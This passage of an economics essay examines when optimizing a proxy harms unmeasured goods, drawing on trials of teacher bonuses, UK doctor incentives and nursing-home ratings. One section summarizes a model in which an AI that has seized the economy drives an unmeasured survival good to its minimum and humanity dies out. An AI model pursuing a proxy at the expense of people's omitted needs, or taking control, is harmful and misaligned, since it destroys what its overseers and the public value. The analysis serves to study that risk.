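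Production determines how far the frontier extends, and preferences determine how bad its worst point is. On the same line, parents who see the goods as perfect substitutes are worst off at the opposite end, with 7.5 units of curiosity and no skill. That outcome is worth 3.75 to them, half as much as the best one.

If the goods are joint products, the frontier can shrink to a single point. On the earlier line for joint production, q = 2.5 + 0.5m, suppose the school can't raise skill above 12. The state with 12 units of skill and 8.5 of curiosity then has more of both goods than any other, so true value is highest there, as is every proxy that rises with both goods. Optimizing such a proxy produces the best feasible outcome even if its weights are wrong, whatever the parents' σ.

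The same is true if the school can waste what it produces, so that every combination of up to 12 units of skill and up to 8.5 of curiosity is feasible, as long as the proxy gives curiosity some weight, however small. If the proxy counts only skill, a school with 12 units of skill and no curiosity scores as well as one with 12 units of skill and 8.5 of curiosity.

Cross and colleagues call a feasible set "sturdy" if no tradeoff proxy can do this kind of damage, and they consider such sets unnatural. One-point frontiers are probably rare, since Marshall's farmers could usually change the proportions of joint products a little. But a short frontier also limits the damage. Suppose the school can trade half a unit of curiosity for half a unit of skill, and no more. The worst proxy then leaves it with 12.5 units of skill and eight of curiosity. Even if parents want skill and curiosity in fixed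 proportions, they lose only half a unit.

Cross and colleagues also show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if the feasible set contains a state on the frontier from which no attribute can fall unless another rises. They don't find such sets natural either, and the ability to waste resources usually rules them out.

As they acknowledge, their theorems show that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The surface in their proof can have whatever shape is needed to pick out a bad point. But the school's equal-weight proxy is the kind of formula people use, so a long frontier is also a practical concern.

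### How easily an optimizer can separate goods

In all these theorems, the optimizer chooses directly among feasible states. A real agent chooses actions, and a single action usually changes many things that people care about. If the available actions raise the measured goods and the omitted goods together, the agent can't sacrifice the omitted goods even though its proxy ignores them.

Suppose the school has ten hours and starts with five units of curiosity. An hour of reading lessons adds one unit of skill, one unit of writing ability and half a unit of curiosity. An hour of drill adds 1.2 units of skill, adds no writing ability and destroys half a unit of curiosity. If the school knows only how to give reading lessons, it ends up with ten units of curiosity. If it learns about drill and cares only about skill, it switches to drill and ends up with two more units of skill and no curiosity.

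If the proxy counts writing as well as skill, ten hours of reading lessons add 20 to it and ten hours of drill add 12, so the school keeps the reading lessons. Curiosity rises to ten units even though the proxy still omits it. The more goods a proxy includes, the harder it is to find an action that raises all of them while harming the rest. Adding goods to a proxy can therefore protect the goods it still omits, if the goods depend on the same activities.

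This protection depends on what the optimizer can do. At a given level of capability, there may be a margin of error within which a proxy still leads to good outcomes, because the optimizer can't yet separate the goods. The margin shrinks as the optimizer discovers more actions. Safety then depends on whether people can give AI systems more accurate proxies, for example by training them on human feedback, faster than the systems get better at separating goods.

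In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) apply Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to a possible scenario in which an AI has taken control of the economy. People's consumption has two components, C₁ and C₂, and the AI's goal includes only C₁. C₂ could be fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. Providing C₂ uses resources and adds nothing to the AI's goal, so the AI reduces it to the minimum and people die out.

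In one variant, the AI can't produce C₁ without C₂ until someone discovers a technology that separates them. Humanity survives until the discovery and goes extinct immediately afterwards, so its expected lifespan after the takeover equals the time the discovery takes. The discovery changes only production, not people's need for C₂.

Growiec and Prettner write consumption as the sum C₁ + C₂, so the components are perfect substitutes as long as C₂ stays above a subsistence level. Below that level people die, however large C₁ is. The catastrophe requires both this survival constraint and the technology that lets the AI ignore it.

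People who expect harm can reply that the goods stay linked in only a few of the many ways the world could be, so optimists have to explain why the actual world is one of them. This is a reasonable demand, especially when the optimizer is far more capable than any so far. But counting possible worlds doesn't show how likely each one is. The theorems don't show this either, because they assume that every attribute competes with every other for resources, which is false for some pairs of goods.

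Existing optimizers offer some evidence. A market rewards firms for profit, customer ratings and good reviews, which together are a proxy for what buyers want. If air conditioners that do well on these measures also serve their owners well, the proxy is still within its margin at the market's level of capability. If they have flaws that buyers would care about but can't observe, the margin is already narrower than customer satisfaction suggests.

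## Telling the two kinds apart in data

Schools with high test scores may also have the most curious pupils, and people in rich countries tend to live longer. These correlations are the easiest evidence to collect about a proxy, but they don't show whether there is any complementarity or, if there is, which kind. Goods can appear together because people want them together, because one process produces both, or because something else, such as wealth, raises each of them separately.

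Suppose a survey covers three schools. One has four units each of skill and curiosity, another has six of each, and the last has eight of each. At least three accounts fit these figures:

- Parents want the goods in fixed proportions, and the schools follow the parents' wishes. Skills and curiosity compete one for one for classroom time, and some schools have more time than others.
- Every lesson yields one unit of each good, and some schools give more lessons.
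- Skills come from lessons and curiosity comes from books at home. Wealthier towns have more of both.

Now suppose the middle school starts to pursue scores alone and raises skill from six to eight.

| Why the goods go together | Response rate | Curiosity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parents want both | −1 | 4 |
| Lessons yield both | +1 | 8 |
| Wealth raises both | 0 | 6 |

The survey can't distinguish these outcomes, however many schools it covers.

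### Income and welfare across countries

The same difficulty affects comparisons of gross domestic product with broader measures of welfare. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP*, combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one score for each country. The score is the share of American consumption at which a person would be indifferent between living as a randomly chosen resident of the United States and living as a randomly chosen resident of that country.

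Across the 13 countries studied with detailed household data, this welfare measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per head, but the median gap between them is about 35%. France has 67% of American income per head but 92% of American welfare, because the French live longer, work less and have less inequality than Americans. South Africa has 16% of American income per head but only 7% of American welfare, largely because of short lives and high inequality.

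The correlation can be high despite these gaps because incomes vary so much. American income per head is about 77 times Malawi's, while income and welfare differ by more than a factor of two only in South Africa. Part of the agreement is also automatic, since consumption is a large component of both measures.

Neither figure measures how much other goods respond to income growth. Income may pay for hospitals, healthy people may earn more, or good government may produce both. The gaps also combine goods that probably respond to growth in different ways. Taking more leisure means giving up paid hours, but a vaccination programme can lengthen lives and raise earnings at the same time. A single welfare score for France doesn't separate these two kinds of relationship.

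The figures aren't evidence about preferences either. To calculate welfare, Jones and Klenow had to choose a utility function, and they chose one in which consumption enters as a logarithm. The 35% gap depends on that choice, so it can't be evidence that the function is correct.

### Two changes that would separate them

Even a school that serves parents perfectly reveals little about preferences or production. It raises skill until the curiosity lost per extra unit of skill equals the threshold U_m/U_q. This number gives the slope that preferences and production share at that point, but not how either would change elsewhere. Learning about production requires changing what the school gains from each good, while learning about preferences requires changing which combinations are available.

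To test for complementarity in production, a district could pay a random half of its schools for test scores, as in field experiments with incentive pay, and measure both skill and curiosity in all its schools. The difference in curiosity between the two groups, divided by the difference in skill, estimates the response rate. The reward has to directly affect only skill. If schools spend the bonus on a library, curiosity may rise for reasons unrelated to lessons. The district also has to try rewards as strong as the ones it plans to use, since a link between goods can disappear under stronger rewards.

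For preferences, researchers can ask people how much of one good they would give up for more of the other, and repeat the question at different levels of each. If parents give both goods equal weight and have a constant σ, they will give up

(m/q)^(1/σ)

units of skill for one more unit of curiosity. When the two amounts are equal, the answer is one unit whatever σ is, so a single question at that point shows only the weights. When skill is four times as plentiful as curiosity, parents with a σ of 2 will give up two units of skill and parents with a σ of ½ will give up 16.

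### Newspapers that seemed to go together

Prices would be a natural source of such variation, but many goods have no price, or one that never changes. Gentzkow (2006) faced this problem in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007), when he studied whether the free online edition of the *Washington Post* was taking readers from the printed paper. He used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003, in which people who read the paper online were more likely to read it in print.

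His measure of complementarity is the extra benefit of reading both editions, beyond the sum of the benefits of reading each alone:

Γ = (U_both − U_online) − (U_print − U_neither).

The editions are complements if Γ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. This is a version of the Edgeworth–Pareto definition for goods that people either consume or don't. The sign of Γ is meaningful here because every extra dollar adds the same utility in the model, which fixes the scale of utility. For two goods, the sign also agrees with the textbook definition based on prices.

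People can read both the print and online editions of a newspaper even if the two aren't complements. Suppose half the population loves news and reads each edition on 80% of days, while the other half reads each on 20% of days. Each person decides whether to read one edition independently of whether they read the other. On an average day, 50% of the population reads the print edition and 50% reads the online edition. If everyone had the same tastes, 25% would read both, but 34% do, because the same people tend to like both.

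A survey of a single day therefore can't separate a positive Γ from correlated tastes. Gentzkow points out that the same data could fit either near-perfect substitutes with highly correlated tastes or near-perfect complements. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of shoppers who fill their baskets with organic goods. They may just like organic food, even if one organic product doesn't make another more appealing.

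Gentzkow used two kinds of additional evidence. One was internet access at work or a fast connection at home, which makes online reading easier but shouldn't make print more or less enjoyable. People with better access read less of the printed paper, whereas they would have read more if the editions were complements. A simple regression based on this idea suggests that reading online makes a person about 40% less likely to read the printed paper over five weekdays, though Gentzkow warns against taking the exact figure literally.

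The other was repeated choice. Someone for whom the editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others. A news lover for whom they are substitutes also reads both often, but more often on different days. In the example above, a news lover's chance of reading online is 80% whether or not they read the printed paper that day. If everyone had the same tastes and the overlap came from complementarity, the chance would be 68% on days with the printed paper and 32% on days without it. Gentzkow had only a limited record of repeated choices, covering the previous 24 hours and the previous five weekdays.

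Without differences in taste, the model implied that the online edition added $10.5 million a year to the printed paper's profits. Allowing for those differences reversed the conclusion. The editions were substitutes, and the online edition reduced the printed paper's readership by 27,000 a day and its profits by $5.5 million a year.

One possible objection is that people who love news choose office jobs with internet access. Adding detailed controls for occupation and industry made the estimated effect slightly stronger, which is somewhat reassuring. Gentzkow also acknowledges that, without price changes, his results depend more on his assumptions about the form of the utility function than they would with richer data. Wang shows how to test for complementarity from repeated choices without assuming a particular distribution for day-to-day shocks, as long as the distribution stays the same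 over time.

### Practices that firms adopt together

A similar problem arises in production. Suppose firms that organize workers in teams also tend to share profits with them. This may be because teams work better when members share in the results, or because talented managers are good at running both schemes.

Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that several common tests for complementarity give biased results when researchers can't observe such differences between firms. The direction of the bias depends on whether the practices really are complements and on whether firms that gain more than usual from one practice also gain more than usual from the other. Under some conditions, different tests are all biased in similar ways, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result.

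Athey and Stern's remedy is to estimate the decision to adopt each practice together with the practices' effect on output. This requires variables that affect adoption but are unrelated to the hidden advantages. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, describes these variables as specific to each activity. For example, a tax break for profit sharing would work if it reached well-managed and badly managed firms alike. If subsidized firms also introduce teams, and gain more from having both practices than the sum of the gains from each alone, the practices are complements. Like internet access in Gentzkow's study, the tax break must directly affect only one of the pair. Athey and Stern's paper sets out the method but doesn't apply it to data.

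*Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, by Masschelein and Moers, compares the two standard tests and helps explain why they need different kinds of firms. One test checks whether firms adopt practices together, and the other checks whether firms with both practices perform better than the separate effects would predict. If every manager chose the best combination, complementary practices would nearly always appear together, leaving few badly matched firms for the performance test to compare. There would be plenty of mismatched firms if managers chose at random, but the adoption test would then find nothing. In a review of empirical studies, Ennen and Richter found mixed evidence of complementarity between individual organizational and personnel practices.

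These tests concern inputs to production, like the tasks in Kremer's model. A positive result is reassuring about an unmeasured input only if the proxy rewards the output that both inputs help produce. If a firm instead pursues one input for its own sake, it has no reason to keep the other.

### How readily people trade market goods for nature

For most pairs of goods, nobody has estimated σ. Environmental economists have done the most work on it.

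The usual method starts from differences in income. If σ is constant, a person's willingness to pay for a little more nature rises by 1/σ percent when their income rises by 1% and the amount of nature stays the same. Drupp and colleagues used this relation in their global analysis. They found that willingness to pay rises by 0.59% for each 1% rise in income, which gives a σ of about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.38 to 2.22.

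The interval understates the uncertainty. With almost no control variables, the same data give an income effect of 0.38 and a σ of about 2.6. An earlier version, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, put the income effect at about 0.8, which implies a σ of 1.25. The estimates also differ by type of ecosystem service, with an implied σ of about 2.3 for water purification and 1.15 for spiritual and religious values. The method also compares surveys from 74 countries, where people differ in much more than income, and those other differences can distort the estimates just as a third cause can distort a correlation between goods.

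Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, avoided this by setting every price themselves. They asked more than 2,000 Germans to divide a budget between income and planting forest trees, and each person made 30 choices with different budgets and prices. The technology of forestry therefore had no effect on the options. Some participants put nearly everything into whichever option was cheaper, as people do when goods are perfect substitutes. Others kept the two amounts equal at any price, which is the pattern for goods wanted in fixed proportions.

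Nearly 1,500 people chose consistently enough to estimate their σ. The median was about 0.4, and the middle half of the estimates ran from about 0.1 to 1. Real and hypothetical payments gave similar results. A revised version, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026), reports the same median, with a long tail of people who treat the goods as very strong complements.

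One method therefore gives a σ above 1 and the other a σ below 1. At the growth rates in the global analysis, a σ of 0.4 would make the relative value of ecosystem services rise by about 7% a year instead of 1.7%.

The experiment is better designed to measure trade-offs, but it may measure the wrong ones. A few euros and a few trees hardly change a person's total income or the size of Germany's forests. Someone who cared only about those totals would treat the options as near-perfect substitutes and choose the better bargain. Participants who divided the money more evenly may have valued the act of giving or followed a rule of thumb about fair shares. The σ of 0.4 for small donations and the σ of 1.7 from surveys about modest improvements are both weak evidence about the loss of most of the world's forests.

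Differences in σ between people also affect average willingness to pay. Suppose income is twice as plentiful as nature, and half the population has a σ of 1 while the other half has a σ of ¼. With equal weights, the first half will pay 2 for another unit of nature and the second half will pay 16, for an average of 9. If everyone had the average value of 1/σ, they would pay only 5.7. *Complementarity Preferences* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026) finds, in an illustration based on the German estimates, that such differences raise average willingness to pay by a factor of 2.3, even after excluding the most extreme estimates.

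### Indices with a built-in elasticity

Governments and international organizations often have to combine goods before anyone has measured σ. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index scores each country on health, education and income. Until 2010, the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, which treats them as perfect substitutes. It then became the geometric mean, which sets σ between them at 1. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 under the old formula and 0.62 under the new one.

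The economist Martin Ravallion accepted that the components should be imperfect substitutes but objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implied. In the 2010 index, the income score is logarithmic and reaches zero at $163 a year, and the health score reaches zero at a life expectancy of 20. If income per head is y and life expectancy is L, an extra year of life counts for as much as an extra

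y · ln(y/163) / (L − 20)

dollars of annual income. For Zimbabwe, with an income of about $176 and a life expectancy of about 47, this is roughly 50 cents. For a country with an income of $45,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is about $4,200. The old formula valued a year of life at about a tenth of annual income everywhere, or some $18 in Zimbabwe.

Under the new formula, 5% growth in Zimbabwe's income would have made up for a fall in life expectancy of more than ten years. The geometric mean gives the most weight to whichever score is closest to zero, and Zimbabwe's income score was almost zero. The change was meant to stop one good from making up for the neglect of another, but it made it easier for income to make up for lost years of life. Ravallion argued that a different formula could have allowed imperfect substitution without this result.

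The choice of mean needs a justification even if the index measures what people are able to do and be, rather than what they would pay for. Data on countries' health, schooling and income can't justify one formula over the other, because both fit the same data. Drupp and colleagues instead asked people about the Ocean Health Index, which uses an arithmetic mean of ten goals such as clean waters and coastal protection. More than 6,500 people in 12 countries made trade-offs between pairs of goals, and their choices implied unequal weights and limited substitutability.

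### What demand for a priced good reveals about an unpriced one

People's purchases sometimes reveal the value of something they can't buy. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler showed in 1974 how this works for goods with what he called weak complementarity. An unpriced good, such as the water quality of a lake, is weakly complementary to a priced good, such as trips to the lake, if people who take no trips don't care about the water quality.

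Suppose a family's demand for trips is 10 − p when the water is dirty and 14 − p when it is clean, where p is the cost of a trip, and that income doesn't affect this demand. At a cost of 4, the family takes six trips to a dirty lake and ten to a clean one. The benefit of the trips, beyond their cost, is the area under the demand curve and above the price:

- ½ × 6² = 18 with dirty water
- ½ × 10² = 50 with clean water

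At a cost of 14 or more, the family would take no trips either way, and by assumption it wouldn't care about the water. Clean water is therefore valuable to the family only through its trips, and its value is the difference between the areas, 32.

This property concerns preferences, but it differs from a low σ. It means that clean water is worth nothing without trips, while trips to a dirty lake can still be worth a good deal. It has to be assumed, because demand data can't confirm it. If the family values the clean lake even in years when it stays home, it may still take exactly the same trips, and the calculation will leave out part of the value.

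Under weak complementarity, a proxy built on people's own choices gives some weight to any quality that affects those choices, which is safer than giving it none. Suppose a park authority tries to increase visits and has no target for water quality. If the lake becomes dirty, the family's visits fall by 40% and its benefit falls by 64%, so the proxy reflects only part of the damage.

The protection depends on what people can see and where else they can go. If the pollution is invisible, the family keeps making ten trips and the authority has no reason to clean the water. If no other school is nearby, parents may keep their children enrolled while curiosity declines. A school paid by enrolment also has a reason to spend more on what parents notice when they visit, such as new buildings, and less on what they would discover only years later.

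## What happened to unmeasured outcomes when people were paid for measured ones

Two randomized trials of rewards for teachers, one in India and one in Kenya, directly estimated the response rate dq/dm and found different results. Evidence from outside education is just as divided, and comes mostly from policies that changed what doctors and nursing homes gained from particular measures.

### Teachers' bonuses in India and Kenya

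Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. They picked 200 at random for bonuses and kept the other 100 for comparison. In half of the bonus schools, teachers' bonuses depended on the average gain of their own pupils, and in the other half on the whole school's gain. Teachers earned 500 rupees (about $11) for each percentage point of improvement in maths and Telugu, the local language, but nothing for improvement in science or social studies. In the first year, the gain had to pass a minimum before it earned a bonus. The average bonus was around 3% of a year's salary.

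After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in maths and 0.17 higher in language, the two rewarded subjects. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which were not rewarded. (A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.) On average, the gains in the unrewarded subjects were about two thirds as large as those in the rewarded ones. This ratio is approximate because only grades 3 to 5 took the science and social studies tests.

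To look for the mechanism, Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared each pupil's maths and language scores with those predicted from earlier results and family background. Pupils who beat the prediction also did better in science and social studies, and this link was about as strong in comparison schools as in bonus schools. Once the analysis accounted for the link, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to the unrewarded subjects. This would be expected if children who read and calculate better also learn more from a science lesson. But the link could also arise because a child who stays healthy all year, or who has an energetic teacher, does better in everything, and one teacher usually taught all subjects to a grade.

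The trial in Kenya was similar in outline. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen by lottery from a list of 100 that needed help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports the results. The prizes were goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. They went to schools whose pupils did best, or improved most, in the district's exams. To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away, the formula gave absent pupils 15 points out of 100 in most subjects, less than the 25 they could expect from guessing.

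By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two thirds of the increase came from more enrolled pupils sitting the exam, though the dropout rate didn't change. The rest came from higher marks, which rose by 0.14 standard deviations. The charity also set its own English and maths exams, which had no link to the prizes and used mostly fill-in-the-blank rather than multiple-choice questions. On these, the prize schools scored 0.02 standard deviations lower than the comparison schools, practically no difference.

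Teachers in the prize schools didn't come to work more often or assign more homework than other teachers, but their headmasters reported more test-preparation sessions. Pupils in these schools also gained more on difficult multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, probably because they had learned not to leave answers blank. After the scheme ended, the prize schools no longer scored higher than the others on the formula used to award prizes.

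The contrast between the two trials is weaker than it looks. Given the margin of error, the true effect on the charity's exams could be anywhere from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.11. Even if the 0.14 gain on the district exams were exact, the response rate could be anywhere from about −1 to +0.8, which includes the Indian figure of two thirds. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out moderate gains in broader learning.

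The trials also differed in which outcomes went unrewarded. In India these were other subjects, while in Kenya they were the same subjects in a different exam, so the Kenyan result concerns whether higher marks reflected more skill. If English and maths hardly improved, the problem was how the scheme measured m, as it is with cheating, and the trial can't show how a real improvement in those skills would have affected other outcomes.

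Glewwe and colleagues raise the same doubt about India, where pupils may have carried test-taking tricks from one subject to another. The maths and language results are some evidence against this, because the Indian pupils improved on open questions as well as multiple-choice ones, and on questions that tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way. The Kenyan pattern isn't unusual, however. Glewwe and colleagues cite a study of a Kentucky scheme in which scores on the rewarded test rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but scores on another test rose much less.

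### Paying doctors for what they record

In April 2004, the United Kingdom began basing up to a quarter of family doctors' income on 146 indicators, known as the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Many of the indicators reward a practice for recording something, such as the blood pressure of its diabetic patients. Every practice joined at the same time, so researchers have no practices outside the scheme to compare with, and their conclusions depend on what they use for comparison instead.

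Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2008), in *Record rewards*, compared five items within the same practices: blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol, body mass index and alcohol consumption. They used the records of about 390,000 patients aged 45 or over in 315 Scottish practices from 2000 to 2006. Whether an item earned money depended on the patient's illness. For people with coronary heart disease, for example, the scheme paid for every item except body mass index and alcohol consumption.

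Among patients with one of the targeted illnesses, recording rose by 19.9 percentage points for paid items, 10.9 points for unpaid items that clinical guidelines recommended, and 5.0 points for other unpaid items. Including the extra unpaid records halves the scheme's cost per additional record, from about £50 to £25.

The estimates are relative to the recording of unpaid items for patients without a targeted illness. If the scheme left doctors less time for those patients, the comparison would exaggerate the spillover. In the 2010 version, Sutton and colleagues report no obvious sign of diverted effort, and recording rose in every group. But effort could still have been diverted, since recording might have risen faster without the scheme.

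Steel, Maisey and colleagues (2007), in *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments*, also found that unrewarded aspects of care improved for illnesses in the scheme but hardly changed for illnesses outside it. Between 2003 and 2005, the share of standards that practices met rose from 75% to 91% for care that earned money, from 53% to 64% for other care for the same illnesses, and from 35% to 36% for illnesses outside the scheme. These are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the gains may have been under way already.

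Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, allowed for earlier trends and reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied 148 English practices and 42 indicators, 23 of which earned the practices money. For each indicator, they projected the three-year trend from 2000 to 2003 and compared it with what doctors did later. In the scheme's first year, paid measurements such as blood pressure checks were 14.5 points above the projection, while unpaid measurements were 0.3 points above it. By the third year, paid measurements were only 3.9 points above the projection, unpaid measurements were 5.6 points below it, and unpaid prescribing was 1.7 points below it.

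"Below" here means below the earlier trend, as unpaid care was still improving. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose reading on record rose from 46% in 2002–03 to 78% in 2006–07, but the earlier trend pointed to 91%. The claim that the scheme damaged unpaid care therefore depends on whether that trend would have continued.

There are reasons to doubt that the earlier rate of improvement would have continued without the scheme. Five of the 17 paid measurements were also below their projections by the third year. Between the first and third years, the paid group as a whole fell further relative to its projection than the unpaid group did. Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before that, and the errors were small. But that test forecast only one year ahead, while the 2006–07 projections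 are for four years ahead. A general slowdown after several years of rapid improvement could explain at least part of the shortfall.

Shared appointments might explain why the British results differ. A doctor who is already taking a patient's blood pressure can easily ask about alcohol in the same visit. This fits the Scottish findings and the difference between illnesses that Steel and colleagues found. It doesn't fully fit the English data, because several of the unpaid measurements that fell behind were for patients with high blood pressure or heart disease, both of which the scheme covered. But those measurements were blood tests, which need a sample and a laboratory, so the spillover may reach only things a doctor can do on the spot. The Scottish data also stop a year earlier, before the clearest part of the English shortfall.

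### Nursing homes and factories

In 2002, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing comparable scores for nursing homes. The scores covered some aspects of care, such as how many residents needed help with daily activities, and left out others. Nobody paid the homes directly for good scores, but families could now use the scores to choose a home. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that demand became sensitive to the scores, which made good scores worth money to the homes.

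The published aspects of quality improved and the unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that the nursing homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they probably moved effort from the unpublished aspects of care to the published ones. Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, explains how to detect the change. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of each home, including many that the scores leave out, and six pilot states published scores before the rest of the country did. Researchers can therefore compare homes in states with and without published scores during the same months.

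The companion paper tests whether a home's goals make a difference. Nonprofit homes shifted towards the published aspects of care as much as for-profit ones, even though they might be expected to protect the unpublished aspects. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were even more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects. A mission to care for residents evidently didn't remove the competition for staff time.

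Care can also shift over time. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) studies how American nursing homes respond to inspections. Around an inspection, homes employ more and better staff, admit fewer people, temporarily discharge more residents and improve patient care. Nearly all of these changes disappear as soon as the inspection ends. If m is care during the inspection and q is care during the rest of the year, the response rate is close to zero. The ratings still help predict which homes are better, even though they overstate the usual level of care.

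Factory work is the simplest case of rivalry, because a worker who spends longer on each item makes fewer of them. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories and more than 2,200 observations. When workers could earn a bonus for each piece, they produced more, but quality, which carried no bonus, fell.

### What predicts the direction

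The last column of the table is the change in the unrewarded outcome divided by the change in the rewarded one, which gives a rough estimate of the response rate. The outcomes differ too much for precise comparisons, and the ratio of −1.4 is large partly because the gain in paid measurements had shrunk by then.

| Study | Rewarded outcome | Unrewarded outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman, second year | +0.22 SD | +0.15 SD | +0.7 |
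| Glewwe and colleagues, second year | +0.14 SD | −0.02 SD | −0.1 |
| Sutton and colleagues, recommended items | +19.9 points | +10.9 points | +0.5 |
| Steel and colleagues, same illnesses | +16 points | +11 points | +0.7 |
| Doran and colleagues, measurement, first year | +14.5 points | +0.3 points | 0 |
| Doran and colleagues, measurement, third year | +3.9 points | −5.6 points | −1.4 |
| Doran and colleagues, prescribing, third year | +2.9 points | −1.7 points | −0.6 |
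| Lu | better | worse | negative |
| Hong and colleagues | more | worse | negative |

Shared inputs best predict whether unmeasured outcomes improve along with measured ones. Reading helps with science, and one appointment can produce several records. In the factory and the nursing home, the rewarded and unrewarded outcomes require separate time from the same person. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from within the British scheme. The same doctors faced the same incentives for the same length of time, but unpaid care improved for the illnesses that the scheme covered and hardly changed for the others. The blood tests in the English data suggest that two outcomes don't necessarily share an input just because they involve the same patient.

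The role of low initial effort is less clear. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue on theoretical grounds that a bonus is more likely to do good where teachers normally make little effort, because the gain from more total work can outweigh the loss from dividing it less well. India fits that description, with about a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. But about a fifth of teachers were absent in the Kenyan schools, and the broader gains didn't appear there. Teacher attendance didn't improve in either trial.

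Teachers differed in how they said they used their extra effort. In India, 42% of teachers in bonus schools said they had set extra homework, compared with 20% in the other schools, and 16% said they had taught outside school hours, compared with 5%. Observers who sat in on lessons saw no difference between the two groups of schools. With slack, m can rise without a cut in q, which is enough for a response rate of zero. A positive rate also requires some link between the two goods.

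How easy a measure is to game affects what we can learn from a study. Persuading enrolled pupils to sit an exam takes a teacher little effort, so it leaves time for other work, but it teaches the pupils nothing. This may be why there were neither broad gains nor clear losses in Kenya. In England, five of the six largest first-year gains were in recording whether patients smoked. Doran and colleagues note that practices may not have asked before, or may have asked without recording the answer. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing home ratings, calls false self-reporting a strong possibility but offers no direct evidence of it. When m rises only on paper, the ratio in the table understates how strongly q would respond to a real change in m, whether q would improve or worsen.

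The Indian trial made gaming harder. Outside teams gave the tests, checked pupils' identities and had the papers marked centrally, and a pupil who missed the final test lowered the teacher's bonus. Two cases of cheating still occurred in the second year, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman left them out of the results. The size of the reward can't explain the difference between the two trials, since the Indian bonus of 3% of a year's salary is about 36% of a month's, well within the range of the Kenyan prizes.

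Short studies can miss changes in direction. In the first year in Kenya, scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations on both the district exams and the charity's exams, but neither gain was statistically significant. In the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better, the gain on the district exams almost tripled and the gain on the charity's exams fell to about zero. The charity had also changed the format of its exams, so the teachers' response may not be the only reason. An evaluator with only the first year's results might have guessed that the goods moved together one for one. In England, unpaid measurements likewise fell below their earlier trend only after the first year.

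However, unmeasured outcomes don't always get worse with time. In India, the gain in social studies grew from 0.14 standard deviations in the first year to 0.18 in the second, and the gain in science stayed at 0.11. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus later scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.3 higher in social studies. People have longer to find ways of raising m at q's expense when a scheme continues, but pupils can also build on the skills they have already learned.

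It is easy to find an explanation that fits so few cases. A better test would be to offer the same bonus in settings where the link between goods differs, such as schools where one teacher takes every subject and schools where each subject has its own teacher. If science still improved in the schools with separate teachers, better reading would be a more likely cause than a more energetic teacher.

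### From a lost outcome to a lower true value

None of these studies tests preference complementarity. They estimate how much q changes, and a fall in q lowers true value only if the loss outweighs the gain from m. In the third year of the British scheme, paid measurements were 3.9 points above trend and unpaid ones were 5.6 points below. Even if the scheme caused both changes, patients were better off overall if a point of paid measurement was worth more than about 1.4 points of unpaid measurement. That is plausible, because the scheme's designers chose what to pay for based on evidence of clinical effectiveness. For prescribing, the threshold is only 0.6.

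Lu makes the same point about nursing homes, where a shift towards the published aspects of care may be a good use of limited resources if those aspects matter most to residents' health. Families respond to published scores, but this doesn't settle whether the shift is worthwhile, because they can't easily compare homes on what the scores leave out.

In the factory case, a fall in quality is not enough to show whether the bonus was worthwhile. Suppose a worker makes 100 items a day, of which two are faulty, and a bonus raises this to 110 items, of which nine are faulty. The number of good items rises from 98 to 101. If faulty items are simply wasted, and materials and the bonus cost little, the firm gains. If the workers behave the same way but each faulty item also does as much damage as a good one is worth, net output falls from 96 to 92.

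None of these schemes reduced the unrewarded outcome, q, to near zero, where a low elasticity of substitution, σ, does the most harm. The studies are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a much stronger incentive pushed q towards zero.

A positive response is easier to interpret. Pupils in India did better in both the rewarded and the unrewarded subjects, so judging by those four subjects alone, they were better off whatever σ is. But the researchers could test only the outcomes they thought of. Extra homework and after-school lessons take up children's free time, and the trial didn't measure play or whether the pupils still wanted to learn afterwards.

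## Whether unmeasured qualities keep up when AI systems are trained on a proxy

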